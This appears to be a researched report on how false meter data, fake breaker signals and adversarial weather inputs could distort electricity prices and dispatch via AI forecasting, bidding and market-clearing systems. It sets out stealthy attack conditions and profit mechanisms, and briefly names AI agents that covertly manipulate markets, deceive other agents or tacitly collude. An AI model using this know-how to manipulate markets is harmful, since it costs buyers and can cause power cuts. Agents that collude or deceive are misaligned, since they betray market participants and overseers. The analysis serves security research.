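# How AI trading and dispatch agents could be manipulated into distorting market prices

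## How prices are set and where AI agents take part

An AI trading agent is a program that reads market data and decides what to buy, sell or offer without a person approving each order. A dispatch agent similarly decides how much each plant or battery in a power system should produce over the next few minutes. Both act on data that someone else supplies, such as meter readings, weather forecasts, news and other traders' orders. A person who falsifies that data may be able to influence the agent's decisions and, through them, the price everyone else pays.

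How far a manipulated AI agent can distort prices depends on how the market turns information into a price. On a stock exchange, trades set the price as buyers' orders are matched with sellers'. In the organised electricity markets of the United States, an operator computes the price every few minutes from the offers and a model of the grid.

### Two markets for the same electricity

Across much of the United States, non-profit operators run both the transmission grid and the wholesale electricity market. *RTO in America*, a guide from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), lists six of them under federal oversight. The state oversees a seventh, which covers most of Texas. Each operator runs a day-ahead market and a real-time market.

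The day-ahead market produces a plan for every hour of the next day. Plant owners submit offers that state how much they will sell at each price, along with details such as the plant's start-up cost, its minimum and maximum output, and how fast it can change its output. Buyers submit bids. In New England, both are due by 10:30 a.m. ISO New England's *An Overview of New England’s Wholesale Electricity Markets* notes that most demand there is bid as a fixed quantity that the buyer will take at any price. The operator then clears the market by deciding first which plants to switch on and then how much each produces, to meet demand at the lowest cost.

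The most expensive plant that the operator needs sets the price for all the plants it uses. In an example from FERC's guide, three plants offer 600 MW at $50 per megawatt-hour, 300 MW at $100 and 150 MW at $150. The price is $50 when demand is 500 MW, $100 at 825 MW and $150 at 975 MW. Because the price rises in steps, the effect of false demand data depends on how close demand is to a step. An error of 20 MW can raise the price by half when demand is around 900 MW, while an error of 250 MW may not change it if demand stays between 610 and 890 MW.

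The real-time market adjusts the day-ahead plan when, for example, a plant fails or the afternoon is hotter than forecast. ISO New England sends plants new output targets about every ten minutes and calculates prices every five. Only departures from the day-ahead plan trade at the real-time price. *Experience with PJM Market Operation, System Design, and Implementation* (Ott, 2003), an account of the operator that serves much of the region between New Jersey and Illinois, gives an example. A customer buys 100 MWh a day ahead at $20 per MWh, then uses 105 MWh when the real-time price is $23. The customer pays $2,000 for the first 100 MWh and $115 for the extra five.

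Hardly anyone checks the wholesale price before turning on the air conditioning, so nearly all real-time demand stays the same when the price changes. If an error pushes the price up, few buyers cut back and bring it down again.

### Two nodes and one line

A node is a point where power enters or leaves the grid, and each node can have its own price. ISO New England prices more than 1,000 of them. The locational marginal price (LMP) at a node is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. According to FERC, it has three parts: the cost of producing the next unit, the cost of energy lost along the way, and the cost of congestion, which occurs when a line is at its limit. Losses are usually small, and congestion causes most of the difference in prices between nodes.

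Penn State's course page *Locational Marginal Pricing* explains this with two nodes and one line. The example here uses the same set-up with different numbers. A plant at node 1 offers power at $20 and a plant at node 2 offers it at $50, each at its true cost. All the demand, 100 MW, is at node 2, and either plant has enough capacity to meet it.

| | 120 MW line | 80 MW line |
|---|---|---|
| Output at node 1 | 100 MW | 80 MW |
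| Output at node 2 | 0 MW | 20 MW |
| Price at node 1 | $20 | $20 |
| Price at node 2 | $20 | $50 |
| Buyers pay per hour | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Plants receive per hour | $2,000 | $2,600 |
| Operator collects per hour | $0 | $2,400 |

With the larger line, the cheap plant serves all the demand and could serve one more megawatt, so both prices are $20. With the smaller line, the cheap plant can send only 80 MW. The other 20 MW, and any further megawatt at node 2, must come from the $50 plant, so the price there is $50. Node 1 still has cheap power to spare, so its price stays at $20. The operator is left with $2,400 in congestion revenue.

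Production costs rise by $600 an hour in the second case, but the buyers' bill rises by $3,000 because the cost of the last megawatt sets the price for all 100. The price at node 2 also rises in a single jump, from $20 when the line limit is 105 MW to $50 when it is 95 MW, and stays at $50 for every lower limit.

A price distortion is the gap between the price a market produces and the price it would have produced with true data and competitive offers. Neither price in the example is a distortion. If the line really can carry only 80 MW, $50 is the correct price at node 2.

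Virtual bids let a trader bet on the difference between day-ahead and real-time prices without owning a plant or using any power. Suppose the day-ahead market clears with the line at 120 MW, and overnight a fault cuts it to 80 MW. A trader who placed a virtual demand bid for 10 MW at node 2 bought at $20 and automatically sells back at $50, gaining $300 an hour. Operators allow this because it tends to pull the two prices together. Virtual demand in an underpriced day-ahead market raises the price there and brings more plants on in time. Ott reports that in 2001 PJM cleared an average of 6,547 MW of virtual supply and 5,393 MW of virtual demand in each hour. Anyone who could influence the real-time price at one node could use virtual bids to profit from it.

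### From the meters to the price

An operator monitors the grid through readings from meters on lines and plants, and on/off signals from the breakers that connect the lines. FMLink's *New PJM state estimator provides big picture of the transmission grid* reported that 46,837 data points fed PJM's system in 2003. The readings are noisy, some go missing and a few are wrong, so the operator runs a calculation called state estimation to find the grid condition that fits them best.

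*Impact of Data Quality on Real-Time Locational Marginal Price* (Jia, Kim and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard form of state estimation. The meter readings are modeled as z = Hx + noise, where x is the true state and the matrix H describes the network. The estimator picks the x that minimizes the squared differences between z and Hx, giving more weight to accurate meters. A bad-data test then checks for readings that do not fit the estimate.

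The two-node grid is small enough to do this by hand. On the day with the 80 MW line, the four meters should show 80 MW leaving plant 1, 80 MW on the line, 20 MW from plant 2 and 100 MW of demand. Suppose the line meter fails and shows 95 MW. If the operator gives all four readings equal weight, the best fit puts the flow at 86 MW. The line reading is 9 MW from that estimate, the largest gap of the four. With meters accurate to about 1 MW, the operator would discard that reading, recalculate, and get 80 MW again. The test detects errors by checking whether the readings add up, so false readings that still add up can pass.

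The operator next compares each estimated flow with the line's limit. The list of full lines, the congestion pattern, goes into the clearing calculation, which looks for the cheapest way to serve a little more demand without overloading any line on the list. In the notation of Jia and colleagues the price at node i is

λᵢ = η − Σₖ Aₖᵢ μₖ

where η is the cost of one more megawatt at a reference point, μₖ is the saving from one more megawatt of room on line k, and Aₖᵢ is the change in flow on that line when node i injects one more megawatt. Take node 1 as the reference. Then η is $20. One more megawatt of room on the line would replace $50 power with $20 power, so μ is $30. Injecting a megawatt at node 2 relieves the line by one megawatt, so A is −1, and the price at node 2 comes to 20 + 30 = $50.

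Once the list of full lines is fixed, this calculation no longer depends on the meter readings. Jia and colleagues prove that the possible states of the grid therefore fall into regions, each with a single set of prices, so a false meter reading changes prices only if it moves the estimate of the grid's state into another region. A false breaker signal is worse because it gives the operator the wrong map of the grid, which shifts the estimate, the boundaries between regions and the prices in each region.

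Their model is a simplification, as they acknowledge, and practice has since changed. In 2003, Ott described PJM as calculating prices after the fact, from the state estimator's picture of what had just happened. A marked-up revision of the market manual from PJM (2020) instead bases the price on forecasted conditions and the latest approved dispatch solution. Meter readings now enter one step earlier, because under tariff language from PJM (2022) the dispatch calculation estimates each plant's starting point from its previous instruction and the most recent state estimate. A corrupted reading could therefore still affect the price, as could a corrupted short-term demand forecast. The day-ahead price, by contrast, depends on offers, bids and the network model, not on live meter readings.

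### The order book

A stock exchange keeps an order book, the list of outstanding buy and sell orders, ranked by price and then usually by time of arrival. If the cheapest sellers offer 200 shares at $10.02 and 500 at $10.03, someone who wants 600 shares at once buys all 200 at $10.02 and 400 at $10.03, which leaves the cheapest offer a cent higher. Purchases push the price up in this way, and sales push it down.

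Orders that never trade can also move the price, because other traders read them. A large buy order at $9.99 suggests demand, and a trading program that sees it may raise its own bid. Placing such an order with the intention of cancelling it is called spoofing. Traders have no equivalent of the bad-data test to protect them from it. That test works because physics ties meter readings to one another, so a single false reading stands out. A spoofed order is a real entry in the order book and differs from an honest one only in the intention behind it.

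### Where an agent can sit

An AI agent can take part in these markets in three positions, and each comes with its own inputs.

The first is bidding or trading, where an agent decides one firm's offers, bids or orders. In electricity, it reads past prices, weather and demand forecasts, fuel costs and the condition of the firm's plant. In securities, it reads the order book, recent trades, news and company records. Competition limits how much the agent's mistakes can change the market price. In the earlier example with the 120 MW line, if a false fuel price leads the agent at node 1 to offer at $30 instead of $20, the price rises to $30 at both nodes. If the agent offers at $90, the plant at node 2 supplies all the demand and the price rises only to $50.

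In the second position, an agent forecasts demand or the output of wind and solar farms, or tells plants and batteries what to do. It may work for the operator or for a private owner. It reads weather data, past demand, live meter readings and equipment limits. A battery's agent also reads prices, to charge when power is cheap and discharge when it is expensive, so a distorted price can affect its next decision. An operator's forecast affects more of the market than any single firm's offer, because everyone's dispatch depends on it.

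In the third position, the agent clears the market itself. It reads all the offers and bids, the state estimate, the forecast, the line limits and the breaker signals. Operators such as ISO New England do this with optimisation software, and staff step in when the software misses something, for instance by raising or lowering the short-term demand forecast. AI could replace the optimisation software with something faster, or it could advise those staff. Because this calculation sets the price, an error in it can distort the price directly, without affecting a marginal plant or misleading a rival first.

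### Three causes that can leave the same price

The simplest way to distort a market through AI agents is to deceive one of them with corrupted input, but an agent can also be the manipulator. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) surveys threats that include agents that covertly manipulate shared environments such as markets, or that deceive other agents to influence their decisions. It presents the threats it surveys as ones that systems of many agents make possible, not ones that people have widely observed.

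Prices can also become distorted without an adversary. Agents that learn from similar data may all move the same way at once, or sellers' agents may tacitly collude, each learning that undercutting the others is unprofitable. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through both possibilities in an imagined smart grid. This scenario shows how such distortions might arise, but it does not show how often they do.

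The discussion that follows is about deceived agents, but the other two causes matter because they can produce exactly the same prices. In the earlier day-ahead market example, the line can carry 120 MW and real demand at node 2 is 100 MW. If 130 MW of demand clears there, the line fills and the price at node 2 goes to $50. This could happen because someone fed the buyer's agent a false heat forecast, because a trading agent added 30 MW of virtual demand to raise the price and benefit another position, or because several buyers used the same forecasting model and it ran high that day. The published prices are $20 and $50 in all three cases. The bids would show the virtual demand, but not the reason for it. To tell the false forecast from the honest mistake, an investigator would need a record of what the agents had read.

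## False meter data and electricity prices: proofs and simulated grids

A broken meter fails the operator's bad-data test because its reading disagrees with the others, but an attacker who can alter several readings at once can make them agree. In *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed that someone who controls enough meters can shift the operator's estimate of the grid without changing the result of the test. Research on false data and electricity prices grew out of that proof.

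### False readings that add up

The readings follow the earlier model, z = Hx + noise. The estimator multiplies them by a fixed matrix K to get the estimate x̂ = Kz. K depends on H and on the accuracy of each meter. Without noise, the estimator would recover the true state x exactly, so KH is the identity matrix.

Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings to shift the estimate by c. The first line below gives the new estimate, and the second gives the new residual, which is the gap between the readings and the values the estimate implies.

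K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack shifts the estimate by c but leaves the residual unchanged. The bad-data test uses only the residual, so it gives the same result as it would have without the attack. A stricter threshold would reject more genuine readings without singling out the false ones.

The earlier two-node grid is small enough to show what such readings look like. On the day with the 120 MW line, plant 1 serves all the demand and the price is $20 at both nodes. The state of this grid is described by two numbers, the flow on the line and the output of plant 2. To make the line look full, the attacker has to add 20 MW to the estimated flow, so Hc is as follows.

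| Meter | True reading | False reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 output | 100 MW | 120 MW |
| Flow on the line | 100 MW | 120 MW |
| Plant 2 output | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| Demand at node 2 | 100 MW | 120 MW |

The false readings are consistent with a grid that could exist, in which everything plant 1 produces goes onto the line and everything that comes off the line goes to customers.

To do this, the attacker must know H, at least for the part of the grid under attack, and must control every meter where Hc is not zero, which here means three of the four meters. Changing only the plant 1 and line meters would fail, because the two meters at node 2 would still show 100 MW of demand and no local production, so 100 MW must be arriving over the line. Jia and colleagues cite a proof that a perfectly undetectable attack is possible if and only if the honest meters cannot determine the state of the grid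 by themselves.

Some undetectable changes need fewer meters. Adding 20 MW to both the plant 2 and demand readings changes only two meters and keeps the estimated flow on the line correct, so it would not make the line look full. It would still give the operator a false demand figure, which matters if the operator uses it to plan the next few minutes.

The attack is harder in a real grid than in the linear model, because real readings depend on the state x through a nonlinear function h. *Data-Driven Detection of Financially Motivated Cyber Attacks in the Energy Market* (Alsharif, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes a review of this field, gives the equivalent attack as h(x + c) − h(x). Unlike Hc, this depends on x, so the attacker needs to know the grid's current state as well as its layout.

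### From a false reading to a profit

Two years after the proof, Xie, Mo and Sinopoli (2011) described how an attacker could profit from false meter data in *Integrity Data Attacks in Power Market Operations*, developing an idea they had first raised at a conference in 2010. Their attacker knows the layout of the transmission system, evades the bad-data test, and profits repeatedly from virtual bids at chosen pairs of nodes. They illustrated the effect on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid with 14 nodes, which engineers call buses.

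In the two-node grid, a trader places a virtual demand bid for 10 MW at node 2, and the day-ahead market clears at $20. False meter readings cannot affect that price. The next day, the false readings in the table make the line look full, so the real-time price at node 2 is $50. The trader sells back the 10 MW and gains $300 for the hour.

Both plants offered power at their true cost, and no buyer misstated its demand. The price at node 2 would have been $20 with true data, so the distortion is $30.

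Other market participants end up paying the $300. Plant 1 sold 110 MW a day ahead, including the trader's 10 MW, but only has to produce 100 MW. If the billing meters are accurate, the plant buys back the other 10 MW at node 1's price of $20, for $200. The operator owes the trader $500 for the same 10 MW. That leaves the operator $300 short, and because it is a non-profit body, it recovers the money from the other participants.

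The trader cannot earn more by bidding above 20 MW, because a larger bid would fill the line in the day-ahead market, raise the price there to $50 as well, and wipe out the gain. The trader also earns the full $300 only if the false readings stay in place for the whole hour. If the operator calculates a price every five minutes, the attack has to work twelve times in a row and earns $25 each time.

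Using a pair of nodes protects the trader from other changes in price. Suppose the trader adds 10 MW of virtual supply at node 1. If prices across the whole grid then fall by $5, the trader loses $50 on the bid at node 2 and gains $50 at node 1. The trader is left with a bet on the price difference between the two nodes, which the false readings change.

The false price also reaches programs that the attacker never tampered with. An AI agent running a battery at node 2 might discharge in response to the $50 price, using up energy that its owner had planned to sell later. Its data feed would be working properly, since $50 is the price the operator published.

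### Why many false readings leave the price alone

In the two-node grid, raising the estimated flow from 100 MW to 119 MW does not change the price. Raising it to 120 MW brings the price at node 2 to $50, and raising it to 150 MW has no further effect. The theorem by Jia and colleagues generalises this to any grid in the linear model, showing that prices change only when the estimate crosses into another region.

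In the proof, each line's limit cuts the set of possible states along a flat boundary, with the line full on one side and not on the other. These cuts divide the set into the regions. The theorem assumes that every congestion pattern produces a well-defined set of prices.

An attacker's success therefore depends much less on the size of the false reading than on how close the line already is to its limit. In the earlier example of a faulty line meter in the two-node grid, an error of 15 MW moved the estimated flow by 6 MW and left a gap of 9 MW between the reading and the estimate. Both effects are proportional to the error. If the operator discards any reading that differs from the estimate by more than 3 MW, an attacker who controls only the line meter can add at most 5 MW to the reading, which moves the estimate by 2 MW. That is enough to bring the estimate to the line's limit when the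 line carries 118 MW, but not when it carries 100 MW.

Jia and colleagues used the regions to search for the most damaging false data. For each congestion pattern the attacker can reach, their method searches for the readings that put the estimate as far inside that pattern's region as possible, so that ordinary noise does not push it back out. The method also limits how much the false data may add to the residual. The attacker then picks the pattern with the largest price change.

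The paper tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. Those with the least used false data that were fixed in advance, whatever the grid was doing, and had limited effect on prices. Attackers who could read half of the meters before altering any had more effect, and those who could read all of them had the most. The paper calls full access unrealistic and includes it to find an upper bound.

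An attacker would not need much computing power. On a 118-node grid, an exhaustive search over the lines near their limits took 1.23 seconds on average. A quicker method took 0.51 seconds and found the same pattern 97.3% of the time.

A small shift in a line's estimated flow can be very profitable when the line is at its limit. *Bad Data Injection Attack and Defense in Electricity Market using Game Theory* (Esmalifalak, Shi and colleagues, 2012) gives an example on a five-node test grid named after PJM. In the day-ahead market, a line is at its 240 MW limit, and the prices at its two ends are $20 and $35 per MWh. The attacker buys 100 MW at the cheap end and sells 100 MW at the expensive end. In real time, the attacker alters two meters by about 8 MW each, which lowers the estimated flow to 236.59 MW. The line now appears to have spare capacity, so the price becomes $30 at both ends, and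 closing the two positions has no net cost. The attacker keeps the day-ahead difference of $15 on 100 MW, or $1,500 an hour.

This is the reverse of the two-node attack, because the false readings hide real congestion. An operator who believed them might send more power down a line that was already full. However, the example treats day-ahead prices as fixed, even though a 100 MW virtual position is large next to a 240 MW line and could narrow the price difference it is meant to exploit.

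The same paper treats the contest over the meters as a game. The attacker can alter two of four exposed meters and the defender can protect two, with each trying to influence how far the estimated flow moves. A fixed choice works for neither side because the opponent could anticipate it, so both choose pairs at random with calculated probabilities. The attacker chooses its most likely pair 56% of the time, and the defender chooses its most likely pair 35% of the time.

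With these probabilities, the estimated flow moves by about 1.9 MW on average, but the price depends on each individual estimate rather than the average. By the paper's figures, the defender covers both of the attacked meters only about one time in seven. The rest of the time, the estimate moves by at least 1.17 MW, enough to make a line exactly at its limit appear to have spare capacity. A defender trying to protect prices would therefore need to solve a different game from the one in the paper.

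### A false map of the grid

A false breaker signal, which misstates whether a line is connected, can change prices even when the estimated flows are right.

A loop of three nodes shows why. Suppose identical lines join each pair of nodes. The $20 plant is at node 1, the $50 plant is at node 2, and 100 MW of demand is at node 3. The line between nodes 1 and 2 can carry only 20 MW. The cheapest way to meet the demand is to take 80 MW from the $20 plant and 20 MW from the $50 plant, which fills that line.

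Power spreads over both routes to node 3. One more megawatt from plant 1 adds a third of a megawatt to the flow on the full line, while one more from plant 2 removes the same amount. Each plant must therefore supply half of the next megawatt at node 3, so the price there is $35.

Suppose a false breaker signal shows the line between nodes 1 and 3 as disconnected. With that line missing from the grid model, power from plant 1 can reach node 3 only through the line between nodes 1 and 2, which is full. The next megawatt therefore has to come from plant 2, and the price at node 3 is $50. If the signal instead shows the line between nodes 2 and 3 as disconnected, the next megawatt comes straight from plant 1 and the price is $20. The line between nodes 1 and 2 is full in all three cases, with the same estimated flow.

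A false signal alone would usually fail the bad-data test, because meters on the supposedly disconnected line would still show a flow. In the attack Jia and colleagues studied, the attacker also alters the readings on that line and at its two ends to fit the false map. They show that the attacker needs only local readings to do this, not knowledge of the whole grid's state. Making a disconnected line look connected is harder because it takes many more readings and breaker signals.

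The changes can still be easy to notice. In the three-node loop, hiding the line between nodes 1 and 3 means hiding the 60 MW it carries, so plant 1 would appear to produce 20 MW instead of 80 MW. An operator who compared that figure with the plant's instructions would notice the mismatch. A line that carries little power would be easier to hide.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on simulated grids with 14 and 118 nodes, running each case 1,000 times with different grid conditions and meter noise. In each run the attacker controlled the meters on and around randomly chosen lines, two in the smaller grid and three in the larger. The researchers set the operator's test strictly enough to reject 10% of honest sets of readings. They designed all the attacks with the linear model, then tried them on both a linear estimator and the nonlinear kind that operators use.

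They averaged the absolute percentage change in price over nodes and runs. The table shows the results for the most damaging false line-status data.

| Test grid | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 66.1% | 95.4% |
| 118 nodes | 22.4% | 76.9% |

The operator's test caught these attacks less than 10% of the time. False meter readings without a false breaker signal had much smaller effects, even though the attacker controlled the same number of meters. Jia and colleagues plot those results as curves without giving the numbers.

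The paper is inconsistent about the nonlinear model. Its discussion calls the effect there "relatively less significant" than in the linear model, but the percentages for line-status data are higher in the nonlinear model for both grids. That remark may have been about meter readings. The introduction fits the numbers better, suggesting that a nonlinear estimator may soften the effect of false meter readings, but that false line-status data combined with false readings can do more damage. The results do not support treating the nonlinear estimator as a defence against false breaker signals.

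The average change of 66.1% counts price falls as well as rises, so it does not mean that buyers paid 66.1% more. A few extreme runs could also account for much of it. The simulations allowed prices up to $500, while the plants in the 14-node grid offered power at between $10 and $31. A jump from $20 to $500 is a change of 2,400%, so if prices jumped this much at every node in one run in 40, the average change would be 60% even if prices stayed the same in all the other runs.

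It is also unclear how the effect changes with grid size, because two grids are too few to establish a trend. The authors conclude that false meter readings matter less in larger grids when the attacker still controls only a few meters, while false line-status data remain a concern at any size. In the linear model, though, the effect of false line-status data was also about two thirds smaller in the large grid than in the small one.

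### Moving demand from one place to another

The false readings in the two-node example can be detected because they overstate total demand by 20 MW. If the operator told plants to meet that extra demand, they would generate more power than customers were using and the grid's frequency would rise, which the operator would notice without checking any line meters.

A load redistribution attack avoids this by keeping total demand the same. The attacker understates demand in one place, overstates it by the same amount in another, and adjusts line readings to match. For example, if the two-node grid has an extra 100 MW of demand at node 1, plant 1 produces 200 MW and sends half of it down the line. The attacker reports demand of 80 MW at node 1 and 120 MW at node 2, with 120 MW on the line. The line appears full, so the price at node 2 goes to $50. The reported total demand and both plants' output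 readings are still true.

Anwar and Mahmood (2026), in *Learning-Based Stealthy Load Redistribution Attacks for Market Price Manipulation in Smart Grids*, asked whether an attacker could manipulate prices with false meter data without having the operator's model of the network. The attacker needs the grid's sensitivities, which are how much the flow on each line changes when a node injects one more megawatt. Operators guard the data behind these sensitivities, but an attacker who can intercept meter readings for long enough can learn about them from how power flows respond to small changes in supply or demand.

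Ordinary regression can in principle recover the sensitivities from those changes, but some readings are missing or badly wrong, and a few of these can spoil the result. Anwar and Mahmood therefore clean the data first. True readings follow a small number of patterns because the same network connects them all, while gross errors are scattered and rare. Their method uses this difference to separate the two, then runs the regression on the cleaned data. With 2% of the readings corrupted, the total squared error of the estimated sensitivities was between 0.12 and 0.26, depending on the noise, compared with between 12 and 16 for ordinary regression.

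The attacker then uses the sensitivities to find the changes in reported demand that add the most flow to a chosen line. Total demand stays the same, and no single reading may change by more than a set percentage.

The attack was tested on the 14-node grid, with 54 meter readings and 13 unknowns. The bad-data test adds up the squared residuals, scaled by the accuracy of the meters, and raises an alarm above 56.94. Readings with ordinary noise should score about 41 on average. In the test, unaltered readings with noise scored 38.94 and the attack scored 37.26, so the false readings looked slightly cleaner than the true ones. An attack with random changes scored about 520,000. Two older attack methods also passed when they used clean data, scoring 43.65 and 48.25, but they set off the alarm by a wide margin when some of that data was corrupted.

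The study also generated 50 attacks at each of three limits, letting reported demand change by up to 5%, 10% or 20%. Most stayed below the threshold, even at the 20% limit.

All the prices in the paper's example lie between $37.50 and $40.50 per megawatt-hour, so no node's price moved by more than $3, or about 8%. That is far below the averages that Jia and colleagues found for false line-status data, although the two experiments used different costs and line limits. The paper makes a good case that secrecy about the network would not stop a patient attacker, but its evidence that the resulting price changes would be large is much weaker.

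An attacker who owns a power plant can profit even if the price does not move. *Financially Motivated FDI on SCED in Real-Time Electricity Markets* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) studies an owner who falsifies demand readings 10 to 15 minutes before delivery. (FDI is false data injection, and SCED is the calculation that finds the cheapest safe dispatch.) The operator's short-term forecast starts from current readings, so the false demand carries into it. The operator then schedules more output from the owner's plant than the grid needs.

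The paper assumes an attacker who knows the operator's forecasting method, costs and network limits. The attacker can alter up to ten meters and change each demand reading by up to 5%. The paper simplifies the forecast by setting it equal to the current reading. It also fixes the price at $30, on the grounds that small changes in the data rarely move the grid into another price region.

In one example on the 14-node grid, true demand is 1,200 MW and the operator does not need the owner's plant. The owner raises every demand reading by 5%, a total of 60 MW, and earns $1,700 an hour. That is close to the $1,800 an hour that 60 MW sells for at $30 per MWh, because the owner has almost no costs. The extra demand does not exist, so the plant does not have to produce the extra power, and the owner falsifies the plant's output meter to hide the difference.

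In a second example, the attacker keeps total demand the same but moves 5 MW of reported demand from one node to another, which raises the owner's gain from zero to $460 an hour. The shift works because one line in that grid can carry at most 400 MW, and the false readings change which plants the operator can use without overloading it. The example is extreme, with 91% of all demand at a single node. When total demand was between 1,200 and 1,450 MW, the average gain over 100 random divisions of demand at each total was more than $400 an hour on the 14-node grid and about $200 an hour on a 30-node grid.

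Because the price is fixed, the attack distorts dispatch but not the price. In the first example, it raised the cost of generation from $24,000 to $25,500 an hour. With stepped offers like those in FERC's guide, 60 MW of false demand could also bring in a more expensive plant and raise the price for everyone, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues did not test that.

The results also show that state estimation can miss some false readings. Where a plant and customers share a node, the power flowing in or out depends only on the difference between production and demand. An attacker can raise both readings by the same amount and leave that difference unchanged, as with plant 2 in the two-node grid. In the 30-node grid, the owner could still gain $1,814.80 an hour when a set of meters sufficient for state estimation was protected.

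### From test grids to working markets

Most research in this field is about attacks. Alsharif reviewed studies published between 2011 and 2024 and found that more than 70% dealt with ways to manipulate prices. About 80% of the attack designs work by misleading state estimation. The review lists only ten studies of defences, and only two of those use market data, such as prices, to detect manipulation.

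Over time, researchers have assumed that attackers know less about the grid. Of the 23 attack designs that Alsharif lists, nine assume complete knowledge of the grid, eleven assume partial knowledge and three assume none. Most early designs needed complete knowledge. In a 2016 design that needed none, the attacker used live readings and caused a large price change by falsifying data from two measurement units. Another design, from 2021, keeps the false prices close to their normal pattern, so that staff watching the market have less reason to investigate.

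An attacker could also target the operator's stored data. If someone changed the recorded limit of the two-node line from 120 MW to 100 MW, the line would count as full and the price at node 2 would go to $50, even though every meter reading was true. Alsharif points out that an attacker has to falsify meter readings again for every new price, while a false entry in the network data can keep working for a long time.

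The algebra holds for a linear model of any size, so a larger grid does not remove the basic weakness. The percentages and dollar amounts may not carry over to a real market, because they come from grids of 5 to 118 nodes with costs and line limits that the researchers chose. Working markets are many times larger. More meters give the operator more untampered readings to check against, but a larger grid also has more lines that could be close to their limits.

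The pricing models are a bigger problem. In the models by Jia and colleagues and by Esmalifalak and colleagues, the state estimate directly determines which lines are full, and so the price. Under PJM's current method, a false reading can change the price only if it first affects the dispatch calculation's forecast or starting point. The attack by Liu, Zhou and colleagues is closer to PJM's method, but they hold the price fixed. None of the simulations described here follows a false reading through a demand forecast and the dispatch to a new price, which is the case that matters most for a market like PJM's today.

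All of these studies also assume that the attacker has already broken in and can rewrite the chosen readings at the right moment and for as long as necessary. With that access, the gains in the examples are fairly small, from a few hundred to less than two thousand dollars an hour. Larger market positions could bring larger gains, though they also move the day-ahead price. Alsharif describes confirmed attacks as rare, which is one reason why researchers depend on simulations. There is therefore little evidence of how often anyone could gain this access, or would think it worth the effort.

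The attacks work on conventional estimation and optimisation software, and they would work just as well if an AI system cleared the market from the same readings, even if it made no mistakes. A better model could not tell that a convincing report of a full line was false without another source of information, such as the plants' instructions, the grid's frequency or meters that the attacker does not control.

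Alsharif's review includes a 2023 study that used reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, to find line-status attacks with limited information about the grid. AI systems that forecast demand or control batteries add inputs to the market, and some of these, such as weather data, never go through the bad-data test.

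## Attacks on AI systems that forecast, dispatch and bid for electricity

A grid operator can check a meter reading against nearby readings, but its demand forecast also depends on a temperature forecast, which usually arrives over the internet from an outside company. An attacker who changes that temperature forecast by a few degrees can change how many power plants the operator switches on. Similar attacks work on machine-learning models that control batteries or replace parts of the operator's software. Most experiments measure forecast errors, costs or power cuts, and few calculate the resulting electricity price.

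### How a small change becomes a large error

Suppose a forecaster uses 100 temperature readings from different cities and hours. A change of one degree in any of them moves the demand forecast by 3 MW, up for some readings and down for others. If every reading is off by one degree in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the forecast typically moves by about 30 MW. An attacker who chooses the direction of each error can make all the effects add up and move the forecast by 300 MW, although no reading is off by more than one degree.

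A change chosen in this way is an adversarial perturbation. If f(x) is the forecast and ε is the largest change allowed to any input, the attacker's best choice against this simple forecaster is

δᵢ = ε × sign(∂f/∂xᵢ)

where the derivative is the sensitivity of the forecast to input i. In a neural network the sensitivities vary with the inputs, so the attacker makes several smaller changes and recalculates after each one.

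An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the sensitivities directly. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, showed two ways to manage without one. The attacker can train a substitute on past demand and weather data and attack that, in the hope that the real model has the same weaknesses. If the forecaster answers queries, as a commercial forecasting service might, the attacker can instead raise and lower one input slightly and see how far the forecast moves:

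∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small number and eᵢ is a change to input i alone.

Weather data are also easier to falsify than meter readings, because no physical law links them in a way that a bad-data test could check. A 20-degree difference between the forecasts for Zurich and Basel would look wrong to an operator, but a three-degree difference would not. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* that temperature data are an easier target than state estimation because they mostly come from external services. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) point out in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* that many of those services also lack strong cryptographic authentication, which would prove that nobody had altered the data on the way.

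Forecasters also use calendar inputs such as the day of the week. Physical laws don't protect these from tampering either, but attackers in these studies don't alter them because the operator knows the correct date. An operator could check the temperatures by comparing forecasts bought from two companies, but this would only reveal changes larger than the usual differences between those forecasts.

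### Demand forecasts and plant schedules

Chen, Tan and Zhang attacked three types of neural network that forecast demand in Switzerland, using real demand and weather data from 2015 to 2017. The networks' average error was between 1.5% and 1.7% on true data, and rose to between 9% and 13% when the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C). Demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, and even changes of 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours.

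The query method did slightly better than the substitute model. The substitute was trained on the same data as the real forecaster, which most attackers could not expect to have.

The researchers then fed the false forecasts into a simplified power system with seven plants and no line limits. The operator used each forecast to choose a day ahead which plants to switch on, then used those plants to meet actual demand in real time. When the forecasts were too high, the operator switched on plants it did not need. With larger temperature changes, the extra cost on some days was between $288,000 and $360,000. This was four to five times the system's normal hourly cost of about $72,000, or roughly a fifth of its normal daily cost.

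Forecasts that were too low did more damage. Over ten weeks of simulated operation with changes of up to 4°F, the operator had to cut off some demand on 27% of days with the substitute method and 31% with the query method. The system had enough plants to serve everyone, but some of them were off. A real operator would try to start another plant on an unexpectedly hot afternoon, but the simulated operator could not do so once the day had begun, so the results probably overstate how often customers would lose power.

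In their other 2019 study, the Chen group added line limits and let the attacker choose which nodes to target. The attacker, who knew the grid's layout, looked for lines and plants close to their limits, then falsified the temperatures used to forecast demand nearby. On a 14-node grid, changes of up to 5°F led to power cuts on more than 100 of 122 days. Falsifying the forecast for a single node was enough on more than 40 days, while true forecasts never led to a cut. The researchers also tried the attack on a 118-node grid but show results for only one day, when false forecasts at a few nodes led the operator to leave several plants off and some lines were overloaded.

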